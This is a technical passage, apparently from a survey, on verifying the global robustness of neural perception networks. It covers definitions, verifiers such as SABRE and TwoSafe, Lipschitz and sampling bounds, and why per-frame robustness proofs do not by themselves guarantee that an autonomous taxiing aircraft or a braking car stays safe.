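A classifier with a single numeric input v shows the difference. Let the first label's probability be e^v/(1 + e^v). The classifier gives the first label when v ≥ 0 and the second otherwise, and its confidence is at least 75% when v is above about 1.1 or below about −1.1. Let τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. The inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are 1.5 apart, which is close enough to compare, and they get different labels, the first with just over 75% confidence and the second with about 60%. This pair violates the 2024 definition, but the symmetric definition holds for every pair because confident inputs with different labels are at least about 2.2 apart.

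The symmetric version is identical to the definition of Leino and colleagues once the classifier replaces every label at or below the threshold with ⊥. By the same halfway argument, the 2024 definition implies the symmetric one at twice the distance.

A network can satisfy either version trivially if its confidence never exceeds the threshold τ. Dividing all its scores by a large enough number achieves this, because it makes the probabilities nearly equal while leaving every label unchanged. A proof is therefore informative only alongside the share of real images for which the network's confidence exceeds τ.

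Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the confidence threshold instead of fixing it in advance. They measure confidence by the margin, and for each class they look for the smallest margin m such that no permitted perturbation changes the label of any image in that class whose margin is at least m. The separate values show which classes the network is weak on, whereas a single overall value would be determined by the worst class.

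Their definition also covers transformations such as brightness changes, rotation and translation, so it provides the global counterpart that Kouvaros and Lomuscio mentioned but didn't define. For one MNIST network, they found the exact margin above which blackening a 3×3 square in the centre of the image can never turn a 2 into a 3. Sampling images gave a value only a third as large, and anyone using it would have wrongly judged many vulnerable images to be safe.

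The example with the digits 2 and 3 is a targeted version, which forbids a change to one particular label. For the runway classifier, engineers could forbid changes from "person" to "no object" but allow changes from "person" to "vehicle", because a taxiing aircraft has to stop for both. The value of m depends on the scale of the scores, so engineers need to compare it with the margins at real images. If nearly all of those margins are below m, the guarantee covers almost none of the images that matter.

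### Allowing rare violations

*Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that worst-case definitions are too strong for practical networks, because real inputs come from a probability distribution and not from an adversary. It proposes that networks only need to be robust with high probability under that distribution. If the probability is 99.9% per frame, a braking network that processes 20 frames a second will still process a frame on which robustness fails about every 50 seconds on average.

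Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, propose a measure called tower robustness. An image is drawn at random with its true label, and a second image is drawn at random from the ball around the first. Tower robustness is the probability that the network gives the second image the first image's true label. A constant network scores badly because its output is compared with the true label. Mu and Lim also prove that certified accuracy estimates a lower bound on tower robustness, since a network that is correct throughout a ball is correct at a random point in it.

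The measure is an average, so it doesn't show how the errors are distributed. One network might fail at 2% of the points in every ball, and another might fail everywhere in 2% of the balls and nowhere else. Both have a tower robustness of 98%. The second network could misread every frame of a particular scene, which is far more dangerous for a car approaching an obstacle. No probabilistic version supports the argument that steps through a sequence of images, because one of the steps could be an exception, where the definition doesn't limit how much the output changes.

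### Counting steps across the image space

For regression, the same argument limits how small δ can be. The largest possible L∞ distance between two images is 1, the distance from a black image to a white one. If ε = 8/255, then 31 steps cover 248 of the 255 grey levels and a 32nd covers the remaining 7. The estimates for any two images in X therefore differ by at most 32δ.

In the taxiing benchmark, the aircraft can be anywhere from 10 metres left of the centre line to 10 metres right of it. A network that estimates both extremes correctly has outputs that span 20 metres, so

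32δ ≥ 20, which gives δ ≥ 0.625 metres.

No architecture or training method can achieve a smaller δ without making the network less accurate. If the estimates may be off by r at each extreme, they need to span only 20 − 2r metres, so allowing an error of 1 metre lowers the smallest possible δ to about 0.56. The general bound is exact for the two-pixel network. Going from a black image to a white one takes ten steps of 0.1, and the output rises by 0.2 at each step, from 0 to 2.

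In practice, the lower limit on δ is usually higher, because camera frames rarely differ as much as black and white images do. If the frames from the two edges of the runway differ by at most 0.5 in any pixel, then 16 steps connect them, and δ must be at least 1.25 metres. Dark or low-contrast images raise the limit further.

Engineers who choose δ without this calculation can specify a property that forces the network to make large errors. For the braking car, distances run from 0 to 60 metres. With ε = 8/255 and δ = 1 metre, the estimates of a network proved globally robust can span at most 32 metres, so the network is wrong by at least 14 metres at one end of the range.

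When δ is feasible, the same count limits how far apart the estimates for different images can be. Two frames at a distance of 0.1 are four steps apart, so with δ = 0.625 their estimates differ by at most 2.5 metres. If one estimate is known to be accurate and the frames' true positions are known to be close, this also limits the error in the other estimate.

### Which images should count

Most images in X are noise, and the global property applies to them as strictly as to images of runways. A network that estimates the position accurately and smoothly on every real runway image would still fail if its estimate jumped by 5 metres between two patterns of static, even though that jump wouldn't affect any flight. Boetius and Leue see an advantage in the abstain class here, because the network can answer ⊥ on noise and needn't be robust there.

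Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that, in theory, the property could apply only to meaningful images, but this requires a formal description of them, which generally doesn't exist. The same obstacle prevented a specification of correctness. A box, which limits each pixel to a range of values, is easy to write down, but it still allows every combination of values within those ranges, and most of those combinations are noise.

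Global robustness can also be assessed on a sample of images, without a description of all of them. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) draws images from a probabilistic program and estimates how often the network fails under random perturbations. The result is statistical and applies only to images that the program generates. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) mentions a definition over a finite set of points. If both x and x′ had to come from the MNIST test set, every classifier would pass at ε = 0.1, because no two images in that set are within 0.1 of each other.

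Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen defend using all images as a safe overestimate of the meaningful ones. If the property holds throughout X, it also holds for every real image, and nobody has to specify which images those are. If the property fails, though, a counterexample made of static doesn't show whether the network is also unstable on real frames, so engineers can't tell from it whether the network needs to be fixed.

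The unrealistic images are also useful because they provide short routes between real ones. Suppose a boundary between tarmac and grass, with a brightness difference of 0.25, moves 20 pixels sideways. Fading directly from the old image to the new one changes all 20 columns of pixels at once. This takes 8 steps of 8/255, so with δ = 0.625 the estimates for the two images differ by at most 5 metres. The images along the way look like double exposures, with half-faded grass over the tarmac.

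If only realistic images counted, the boundary would have to move across the picture, changing the columns one after another. That would take at least 140 steps, and the bound would grow to more than 85 metres, over four times the width of the runway.

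## How global robustness is checked

To check global robustness, a verifier searches for the two close images whose outputs differ most. In practice, it often computes only an upper bound on that difference, and the property holds if the bound is at most δ.

For the two-pixel network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), the limit depends heavily on the method. The hand proof above shows that the largest difference for ε = 0.1 is exactly 0.2. A verifier built for local checks could instead bound the output over the whole image space. Since f ranges from 0 to 2, this gives a limit of 2 on the difference, which is ten times too high. This method ignores the requirement that the two images be close, so it allows one to be black and the other white.

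It is better to calculate from the start with differences, meaning a quantity's value at x′ minus its value at x. Each pixel changes by at most 0.1, so the input of each ReLU changes by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so its output also changes by at most 0.2, and f changes by at most 0.4. This bound is still twice the true maximum change, because the two ReLU inputs can't both rise by 0.2. The input x1 + x2 rises by that much only if x2 rises, and x1 − x2 does only if x2 falls.

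### Twin networks

Exact methods run two copies of the network, one on x and one on x′. In a mixed-integer program, each copy has its own binary variables for its undecided ReLUs. The solver maximises the difference between the two outputs while keeping the inputs within ε of each other. *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* calls this the basic twin-network encoding, because it links only the inputs and outputs of the copies.

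The basic encoding gives the correct answer of 0.2 on the example, but its running time grows quickly with network size. On networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, Reluplex took 2 seconds with 8 hidden neurons and 8 hours with 16, and it didn't finish within a day with 32. A mixed-integer solver took 74 seconds with 32 neurons but didn't finish within a day with 64.

Replacing the ReLUs with linear bounds makes the problem much faster to solve, but in a basic twin it also allows the same ReLU to have different outputs in the two copies when both receive the same image. Over the whole image space, the second ReLU's input x1 − x2 runs from −1 to 1. When that input is 0, the linear bounds allow any output from 0 to 0.5, so the solver can assign 0 in one copy and 0.5 in the other. The resulting limit on the example is 0.7, which is looser than the limit from the simple calculation with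 differences.

The interleaved encoding restores the connection by adding two variables for every hidden neuron: the difference between the copies before the ReLU, and the difference after it. In the example, let d = Δx1 − Δx2 be the change in the second ReLU's input. Since d lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the ReLU's output changes by at least 0.5d − 0.1 and at most 0.5d + 0.1. The first ReLU is active for every image, so it passes its difference on unchanged. This gives

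Δf ≤ (Δx1 + Δx2) + 0.5(Δx1 − Δx2) + 0.1 = 1.5·Δx1 + 0.5·Δx2 + 0.1 ≤ 0.3.

To save time, the method analyses only two or three layers together and treats only some of the neurons more exactly. On the fuel networks with up to 32 neurons, its limits were between 13% and 40% above the exact values. It took 50 seconds on the 64-neuron network, which the exact methods couldn't finish.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tool, VHAGaR, makes the mixed-integer search smaller. It searches for the smallest margin above which a given perturbation can never change the label, and it uses dependencies between the two copies of the network to rule out combinations of ReLU states. For example, if the perturbation blackens a small square of the image, a first-layer neuron that takes no input from the square has the same value in both copies, so one variable can serve for both. If a neuron has only positive weights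 on the pixels in the square, blackening them can't raise its value, so it can't be off for the original image and on for the altered one. If the solver runs out of time, it can still return two limits. The network is robust for margins above the upper limit and not robust for margins below the lower one, while margins between the two remain undecided.

### Splitting on the sign of a difference

Branch and bound can close the remaining gap between 0.3 and 0.2, and the most effective split in the example is on the sign of d. If d ≥ 0, the second ReLU's output rises by at most d, so

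Δf ≤ (Δx1 + Δx2) + (Δx1 − Δx2) = 2·Δx1 ≤ 0.2.

If d ≤ 0, that output can't rise, so Δf ≤ Δx1 + Δx2 ≤ 0.2. Swapping the two images gives the same limit for a fall in f. A local verifier would split on the sign of x1 − x2 instead. Splitting in one copy leaves the limit at 0.3, and splitting in both produces four cases rather than two.

Fukuda and colleagues built a tool, SABRE, that splits only on differences. It first runs RaVeN, an existing verifier that bounds the differences layer by layer, and splits if the result is inconclusive. To choose the next split, it estimates how much each candidate would tighten the bound on the output. With random choices, it solved far fewer problems, for example 9 instead of 33 on traffic signs.

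| Data | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Also solved by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 |

The time limits ranged from 7 minutes for ACAS Xu to 2 hours for the hardest CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign problems. Splitting on individual ReLUs, as local verifiers do, solved at most 12 of the additional ACAS Xu problems. It did better than SABRE on CIFAR-10, solving up to 31 problems. Its advantage came from the smallest perturbations, ε = 1/256, where it solved 16 problems and SABRE solved 5. At ε = 3/256, SABRE solved 8 and ReLU splitting solved 4.

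SABRE isn't complete. Even when d is known to be positive, the ReLU's output can rise by any amount from 0 to d, so the bounds can remain too loose after every possible split. Local branch and bound avoids this because fixing the sign of a ReLU's input makes the ReLU linear.

Although they are called global, the image results also cover only a small part of the input space. For each image problem, Fukuda and colleagues required robustness only for pairs of images in a small box around one picture, where each pixel may differ from the picture by at most a set amount, between 2/256 and 12/256. A proof for such a box is stronger than a local one, but the next camera frame may still lie outside every box.

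### Differential zonotopes

Zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus noise terms between −1 and 1, can also represent differences between the two copies. If a verifier runs a separate zonotope through each copy, the error terms for the undecided second ReLU are independent, so subtracting the results gives a difference anywhere between −1 and 1, even for two identical images. Athavale and colleagues therefore propagate one zonotope for each copy together with a third for the difference, which they update from the previous layer's difference. For identical images, the third zonotope stays at exactly zero.

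The inputs need careful encoding. If both pixels used the same noise term, the two images would always be identical and the proof would miss every real perturbation. If the verifier simply added a perturbation of 0.1 to the second pixel, its value could run from −0.1 to 1.1, which includes impossible images. Athavale and colleagues give the two pixels one shared term and one small term each:

x = 0.5 + 0.45·e0 + 0.05·e1,  x′ = 0.5 + 0.45·e0 + 0.05·e2.

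Both values then stay between 0 and 1, and they never differ by more than 0.1. The formulas cover every such pair.

When the result is inconclusive, the verifier splits the range of a noise term. Splitting e0 at zero gives the pixel ranges 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1, which overlap just enough that at least one of them contains both values of any close pair. Cutting the pixel range itself at 0.5 would be unsound, because neither half would contain both 0.48 and 0.52.

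The tool TwoSafe checks the confidence-based properties for classifiers. For every pair of different labels, it uses a linear-programming solver to determine whether x could get one label and x′ the other, both with confidence above τ. Confidence above τ = 0.9 requires the leading score to exceed every other score by more than ln 9, or about 2.2. If the solver rules this out for every pair of labels, the network is robust.

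Athavale and colleagues say the previous confidence-based method is limited to 15 ReLUs. That method reported false counterexamples on a network with 16 inputs and two layers of 40 ReLUs that classifies particles at CERN, partly because the method's approximation of the confidence can be off by as much as 0.40 with five classes. On the same network, with ε = 0.001, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property for τ = 0.8 in 58 seconds but timed out at τ = 0.7.

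The largest network in the TwoSafe evaluation recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor values scaled between −1 and 1, and has 500 ReLUs. With ε = 0.001, TwoSafe proved the symmetric property for every threshold τ tested, from 0.6 to 0.99, in 6 to 12 seconds and without splitting. With ε = 0.01, it proved the property for τ = 0.9, found a counterexample for τ = 0.6 and timed out for the two thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. The network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier.

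The deepest network, from ACAS Xu, has only 5 inputs but six layers of 50 ReLUs. With τ = 0.6 and ε = 0.001, the proof took nearly two hours and 168,798 splits. The proof covers only part of the input range. TwoSafe's quick check found no input in that part for which the network's confidence exceeds the threshold, so the guarantee may not apply to any input.

### From 561 inputs to 216,000

These are among the largest proofs that cover a whole input range rather than a box around one image:

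| Task and method | Inputs | Network | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, TwoSafe | 5 | 6 layers of 50 ReLUs | 0.001 | proved for τ = 0.6 in 1.9 hours |
| Activity recognition, TwoSafe | 561 | 500 ReLUs | 0.001 | proved for τ = 0.6 in 11 seconds |
| MNIST digits, interleaved twin | 784 | 5,824 neurons | 2/255 | two scores change by at most 1.175 and 1.521, in 3.5 hours |
| Distance to the car ahead, interleaved twin | 3,456 | 5 layers | 2/255 | δ = 0.0568, no runtime reported |

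The upper bounds in the digit result are probably quite loose. Attacking every image in the dataset changed the two scores by at most 0.407 and 0.519, so the true maximum changes lie between these figures and the bounds, which are almost three times as high.

The distance network is the closest of the four to a vehicle's perception system. According to *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, it reads 24×48-pixel colour images from a simulated camera and estimates the distance to the car ahead, which should stay between 0.5 and 1.9. The certified δ is about 4% of that range, small enough for the paper to use it in a safety proof for the car. The proof doesn't cover the whole image space, because each pixel may vary only within limits chosen for this scene.

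A full TaxiNet image has 216,000 inputs, about 60 times as many as the distance network and nearly 400 times as many as the activity network. TinyTaxiNet, with 128 inputs and 32 ReLUs, is well within the sizes in the table. But the difficulty also depends on δ, and a value small enough to be useful may be much harder to prove than a larger one.

A larger range of images also makes a network of the same size harder to analyse. Fukuda and colleagues let different shares of the inputs vary and counted the undecided ReLUs in both copies of a network. On average, 17 of 2,068 ReLUs were undecided when an eighth of the inputs varied, and 406 were undecided when all of them varied. The number should be higher still over the whole image space, since a ReLU that is off for every possible image contributes nothing to the network. Cutting the image space into smaller boxes doesn't solve the problem,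 because halving the range of each pixel in TinyTaxiNet's images already produces 2^128 boxes, or about 3 × 10^38.

### Lipschitz bounds

If a network has Lipschitz constant L over the whole image space, it is globally robust for every ε, with δ = Lε. The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the norms of the layers, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a difference between two inputs. For the L∞ distance, the norm of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the two-pixel network, the first layer has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is 2. The output layer has the single row (1, 1), so its norm is also 2. The ReLUs contribute a factor of 1, so the bound is 2 × 2 = 4, while the true constant is 2.

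With ε = 0.1 this gives δ = 0.4, the same overestimate as the simple calculation with differences, and for the same reason. Each layer's norm is based on the worst possible change for that layer, but the worst changes for different layers may not be able to occur together. The error multiplies with depth, so if the estimate for every layer is too large by a factor of 2, the estimate for ten layers is too large by a factor of about 1,000. The size of the error also depends on the distance measure. With L2, both layers of the example have norm √2, and their product, 2, is the exact constant.

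Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds for L2 by analyzing all the layers together. If a ReLU's input changes by u and its output by v, then v lies between 0 and u, so v(u − v) is never negative. The solver combines these inequalities for all the ReLUs and searches for the smallest L that they guarantee. For the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), whose output is always 0, the layer norms multiply to 2 and the semidefinite bound is 1. The true constant is 0, but the inequalities constrain each ReLU separately, so they allow the two outputs to change by different amounts. In its direct form, the method uses a matrix with a row and a column for every input and every hidden neuron. For a full TaxiNet image, the inputs alone would give this matrix more than 46 billion entries.

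A general verifier can also test a proposed constant K exactly. Boetius and Leue connect two copies of the network to an output that calculates

K·‖x − x′‖ − ‖p(x) − p(x′)‖.

K is valid if this is nonnegative for every pair of images, however far apart. The search is then as hard as in any other twin network.

Engineers can avoid the search by building a network whose constant is small by design, for instance by keeping the norm of every layer at 1 or below. SortNet, described above, guarantees L = 1 in the L∞ distance. Suppose such a network estimates the taxiing aircraft's position and multiplies its result by 20 to get metres. With ε = 8/255, it is globally robust with δ = 0.63 metres for images of any size. This is almost exactly the smallest δ that allows correct estimates at both edges of the runway.

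Such networks are currently much less accurate. On CIFAR-10, SortNet's ordinary accuracy is about 34 percentage points lower than that of the network Melis and colleagues trained only on attacked images, although part of the gap comes from that network's smaller ε. In a position estimate, lower accuracy would mean an error in metres, and a better δ wouldn't make up for it.

### Estimates from samples

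Sampling only requires running the network repeatedly, so it works for networks of any size. Drawing images and attacking each one gives a lower bound on the largest output change, as with the MNIST network above. Sampling can't give an upper bound, because the worst pair of images may not be near any image in the sample.

Mu and Lim use a statistical test to estimate tower robustness, the probability that a network is correct at a random point near a random image. They choose a tolerance κ and an error rate α. For each test image, they draw n random images from the ball around it and count the number k that the network gets wrong. If a fraction κ of the ball were misclassified, the chance of seeing k or fewer errors would be

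Σ C(n, i)·κ^i·(1 − κ)^(n−i), summed over i = 0 to k.

The image passes if this chance is at most α. For example, with κ = 1% and α = 0.1%, 688 draws without an error are enough, since 0.99^688 is just under 0.001. Mu and Lim calculate the sum exactly because the usual approximation can be inaccurate when the sample is small or errors are rare.

If a share P of all images passes, tower robustness is at least (1 − κ)(P − α)/(1 + α). With P = 95% and the values above, this lower bound is 93.9%. Testers estimate P from a finite set of images, and with 1,000 images the estimate is uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way.

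The confidence statement applies to an average over images from the same source as the test set, not to any particular frame. If the network fails in one millionth of the ball around an image, 688 draws from that ball have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the image will almost certainly pass.

Random draws also differ from many real changes. If every entry of a full TaxiNet image changes independently by a random amount of up to ε, the changes nearly cancel, and the average brightness typically moves by about ε/800. A passing cloud can darken every entry by ε at once. That darker image is also in the ball, but random sampling will almost never produce anything like it.

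## Why robustness does not imply a safe system

Engineers prove that a perception network is robust because they want the vehicle to be safe. Written out, the inference is:

the network is robust, therefore the closed loop never enters an unsafe state.

The inference is invalid as it stands, because the first half concerns pairs of images and the second half concerns positions and speeds over time. To repair it, choose reference conditions e₀, such as clear weather at noon, and call c(s, e₀) the reference image of state s. Four more premises are then enough:

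1. Accuracy: at every reference image, the estimate is right to within r, so |p(c(s, e₀)) − s| ≤ r.
2. Coverage: a verifier has proved the network robust at the reference image of every state that the vehicle enters.
3. Perturbations: whatever the conditions e, the real image c(s, e) lies in the perturbation set around the reference image.
4. Tolerance: the controller and the dynamics keep the vehicle safe under any sequence of estimation errors up to r + δ.

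The first three premises, together with robustness, limit the error in every frame:

|p(c(s, e)) − s| ≤ |p(c(s, e)) − p(c(s, e₀))| + |p(c(s, e₀)) − s| ≤ δ + r.

Given tolerance, this limit on the error implies that the vehicle stays safe. The states that the vehicle enters depend on the errors, which could make the argument circular. Engineers can avoid this by fixing a region of states in which the first three premises hold and showing that an error of at most r + δ never takes the vehicle out of that region in a single step.

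Accuracy, coverage and perturbations all involve the camera map c, so a tool that has only the network cannot check them. Tolerance involves neither the camera nor the network. In each of the following counterexamples, one premise fails while the other three hold, so the argument needs all four.

### A robust network with the wrong answer

Suppose the taxiing aircraft carries a network that reports "0 metres, 0 degrees" for every image. Like any constant network, it is robust with δ = 0 for every ε, so the perturbation set can be the whole image space, including images with fog, snow and darkness. The robustness guarantee therefore covers every image and every perturbation. The controller works well with accurate estimates, but this network's estimates are wrong whenever the true values are not zero.

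The aircraft starts 8 metres from the centre line, its nose pointing 2 degrees away from the line. The network's output puts the aircraft on the centre line and parallel to it, so the steering rule gives φ = 0 and the aircraft rolls straight on. At 5 metres per second it drifts sideways at 5 × sin 2°, or about 0.17 metres per second. It covers the remaining 2 metres and crosses the runway's edge after about 11.5 seconds.

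A network can also follow the scene closely and still be dangerous. For example, a braking controller might apply the brakes fully once the estimated distance to an obstacle falls to 30 metres. If the estimates are correct, a car travelling at 20 metres per second stops about 5 metres short. With the equally robust network from earlier, which adds 10 metres to every distance, the car starts braking at a true distance of 20 metres and hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

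An ordinary accuracy test would reveal both networks' errors within minutes, but it checks only a sample of reference images. The safety argument requires accuracy on all reference images, and nobody could write that correctness specification without the camera map.

### Frames outside every proof

At 20 frames a second, a camera takes 12,000 frames in ten minutes. If a verifier certifies all but 1% of them, the controller acts on 120 uncertified estimates, or six seconds' worth. Whether those six seconds matter depends on how they are spread over the ten minutes.

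In the taxiing benchmark, the camera delivers one image per second, so if 1% of frames are uncertified, ten minutes contain six uncertified frames out of 600. Suppose that the network is exact on certified frames, and that on an uncertified one it places the aircraft 10 metres on the wrong side of the line with a heading of zero. If the aircraft is actually on the centre line, the steering rule then gives φ = 7.4 degrees. After one such frame the aircraft has turned by about 7 degrees and drifted 0.3 metres. The next few correct estimates bring it back, so six bad frames spread over ten minutes do no harm.

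If the bad frames come in a row, as they might on a stretch of wet tarmac, the errors build up. After four bad frames, the aircraft is about 5 metres off the line and points 30 degrees away from it. Correct estimates can still bring it back, although it first drifts out to about 7.5 metres. After five, it is nearly 8 metres off and points 37 degrees away, and it leaves the runway even if every later estimate is perfect.

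This calculation favours the network because it assumes exact estimates as soon as the bad stretch ends. After four bad frames, the camera looks across the runway at 30 degrees from 5 metres off the line. Test images recorded while somebody steered properly will include few views like that. The network's outputs determine where the vehicle goes and therefore which images come next, so an error can take the vehicle to places where further errors are more likely. A share of 1% measured on well-steered runs is therefore weak evidence of the share on a run that has started to go wrong. Mitra and colleagues similarly warn that the guarantees of perception models built from recorded data hold only while the vehicle stays within a narrow operational design domain, the set of conditions it was designed for.

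A proof of global robustness over the whole image space does supply the coverage premise, but it leaves accuracy, perturbations and tolerance open.

### Fog and shadow

Fog and shadows can move an image outside the ε-ball around the clear one. Suppose fog mixes every pixel half and half with a grey of 0.7. Tarmac with a brightness of 0.3 then rises to 0.5, and this change of 0.2 is more than six times the usual ε of 8/255. A shadow that halves the brightness of a road surface from 0.4 to 0.2 changes its pixels by the same amount.

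A braking network can therefore pass every local check and fail in fog. Suppose a network gives the exact distance for every clear image and every image within 8/255 of one, except where the balls around images of different distances overlap. There it gives an estimate between the two distances, which satisfies a moderate δ. For all other images it reports 60 metres. Accuracy and coverage hold for every distance, and the controller is good. When the car approaches an obstacle in fog at 20 metres per second, the network keeps reporting 60 metres, so a controller that doesn't brake at that distance never brakes. If the fog hides the obstacle's approach from 60 metres onwards, the car hits it at nearly 10 metres per second, having slowed somewhat even without a braking command.

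Global robustness rules out this particular network, but it only weakly limits the error in fog. If fog changes no pixel by more than 0.2, seven steps of at most 8/255 connect the clear image to the foggy one, so the two estimates differ by at most 7δ. The braking network can be correct at both 0 and 60 metres only if δ is at least 1.9 metres, so fog could still change the estimate by about 13 metres.

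Seshia raises three questions about research on altered images, using the example of a street sign that a network labels "bird house" after a small mutation. He asks whether such mutations can occur in the environment, what happens under large pixel changes that leave the scene equivalent, and how the error affects the system that contains the network. Fog and shadow are examples of the large changes in the second question, which a small ball around an image leaves out. The first question points to the opposite problem, since most of the noise patterns inside the ball will never reach the camera unless somebody puts them there. Verifiers spend much of their time on those patterns, although omitting them from a proof would make no difference to a drive without an attacker.

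### How much error the loop tolerates

Seshia's question about the system remains even when the error in every frame is small. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, by Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), separates proofs about the learning component from proofs about the whole system because the loop's behaviour depends on the physical dynamics as well as the network.

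A model with a single number as its state is enough to show how. Let s be the vehicle's sideways distance from the line. Without steering, s grows by a factor a at each step, and the controller subtracts k times the estimate ŝ:

s′ = a·s − k·ŝ.

Suppose the network is exact at the reference images, so r = 0 and the estimate is ŝ = s + w with an error w of at most δ in either direction. Substituting gives

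s′ = (a − k)·s − k·w, and therefore |s′| ≤ q·|s| + kδ, where q = |a − k|.

Applying this inequality t times gives

|s(t)| ≤ q^t·|s(0)| + kδ·(1 + q + q² + … + q^(t−1)).

If q is below 1, the first term shrinks to nothing and the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − q). The vehicle therefore ends up within

kδ / (1 − |a − k|)

of the line, apart from a remainder that vanishes with time. If q is 1 or more, the inequality gives no lasting limit. With δ = 0.5 metres, three combinations of vehicle and controller give three different results:

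| a | k | q | Lasting limit on the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.75 metres |
| 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 1.5 metres |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 1.05 | none |

The limits are exact, since a constant error is enough to reach them. If the network always underestimates the distance by 0.5 metres, a vehicle 0.75 metres off the line receives an estimate of 0.25 metres. With a = 1.1 and k = 0.3, its next deviation is 1.1 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.75 metres, so it stays where it is. With k = 0.15, the same happens at 1.5 metres.

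All three rows can use the same network with the same robustness proof. Boeing allows the vehicle to deviate 1.5 metres from the centre line. The stronger steering keeps it well within that distance, while the weaker steering lets it deviate by the full 1.5 metres. If the network is also off by r = 0.2 metres at the reference images, the total error is 0.7 metres. The bounds on the deviation then grow to 1.05 metres for the stronger steering and 2.1 metres for the weaker, so the vehicle with the weaker steering breaks the requirement.

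In the third row, better perception doesn't help. Even with perfect estimates, the deviation grows by 5% at each step, so a vehicle that starts 10 centimetres off the line is more than 10 metres off after 95 steps. Stronger steering would solve the problem, since k = 0.3 lowers q to 0.9 and limits the deviation to 1.5 metres. Steering can also be too strong. For a = 1.1, the limit is smallest at k = 1.1, where it is 0.55 metres. Beyond k = 2.1, the vehicle overshoots by more at every step.

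An error in estimating one state variable can cause a deviation in another. In the taxiing benchmark, suppose that the position estimate is exact and the heading estimate is always too high by b degrees. The aircraft settles parallel to the line where the steering command is zero, so 0.74·y + 0.44·b = 0, which gives y = −0.59·b. A heading bias of about 2.5 degrees therefore holds the aircraft 1.5 metres off the line. TaxiNet's mean heading error is 7.9 degrees, and if all of that were a constant bias, the same steering rule would hold the aircraft 4.7 metres off. An engineer who picks δ for the heading because it looks small in degrees can easily miss the position error it allows.

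### An attacker who adapts over time

In this derivation, an attacker may choose the errors while watching the vehicle. An ordinary robustness proof covers every image in the ball, so it holds however the attacker chose the image. If a verifier has certified every frame the vehicle can encounter, the proofs for single frames combine into a guarantee for the whole run.

Per-frame guarantees no longer combine into a guarantee for the whole run once some frames lack a certificate. Unlike weather, an attacker can target those frames. The attacker can use the permitted error of δ in frame after frame to push the vehicle towards states where certificates are unavailable, and then attack there. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the guarantee fails at even one step, the certificate for the whole run becomes vacuous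 or impractical to compute. They study networks that learn by trial and error to choose actions directly from observations, combining the roles of p and k.

Their attacker has a total budget B for the run instead of a fixed allowance per frame. If ε_t is the change to frame t, the condition is

√(‖ε_1‖² + ‖ε_2‖² + …) ≤ B,

and the attacker can divide the budget freely. In the video game Pong, for instance, it pays to save it for the moments when the ball is close to the paddle. Certificates for single frames cope badly with this. Suppose that each of the 50 frames in a braking manoeuvre has a certified L2 radius of 0.32. An attacker who changes all the frames equally can spend a total of 0.32 × √50, or about 2.3, without exceeding any of the certificates. One who spends only 0.33, all of it on the frame that matters most, exceeds that frame's certificate. The 50 certificates together therefore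 cover a freely divided budget of only 0.32.

Randomized smoothing has a further difficulty because its proof for a single image relies on the attacker only shifting the distribution of noisy copies, without changing its shape. During a run, the random noise in the first frame affects what the vehicle does, and the attacker can see the result before changing the second frame. The attacker could, for example, shift the second frame only if the noise in the first sent the car to the left. Then only part of the joint distribution over both frames shifts, so the formula for a shifted distribution no longer applies.

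Kumar and colleagues solved this by proving a new version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the statistical result behind randomized smoothing. They show that no adaptive attacker can do more damage than the worst case for one who spends the whole budget on a single entry of the first observation. That brings the problem back to a simple shift. If the vehicle adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every frame and achieves some result with probability p when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it achieves that result with probability at least

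Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the formula for a single smoothed image, with the distance between two images replaced by the budget for the run. For example, if p = 99% and B = σ, the guarantee is about 91%.

The result can be any yes-or-no property of the run, such as whether the aircraft stayed on the runway. Kumar and colleagues use the total reward in four simple games and control tasks. On two of these tasks, Pong and balancing a pole on a cart, the average score they could guarantee against every attacker was higher than the score undefended networks achieved against a practical attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses convex optimisation to certify the total reward against the same kind of attacker.

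This guarantee concerns the whole system and doesn't require the network to be robust in any particular frame. A per-frame proof doesn't provide p, the probability that the whole loop succeeds, so someone has to measure it by running the vehicle or a simulator many times. The budget is also small for a long run. Spread evenly over the 12,000 frames of a ten-minute drive, it allows each frame a change of only B/110, and fog would exceed the budget almost immediately.

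### One requirement among many

Researchers who verify robustness can reply that it is one requirement among many and that nobody claims it is sufficient for safety. On this view, criticising it for not guaranteeing safety is like criticising a brake test for not checking the steering. The careful literature takes this position. Mitra and colleagues describe a 2018 white paper that grouped a perception network's inputs into regions, proved properties of its outputs on each region with Reluplex, and used these properties as a contract for the network. They say the contract is guaranteed to hold but isn't necessarily sufficient to prove that the system is safe. They also doubt that people can easily write robustness contracts by hand that are both simple enough for existing tools and strong enough for safety.

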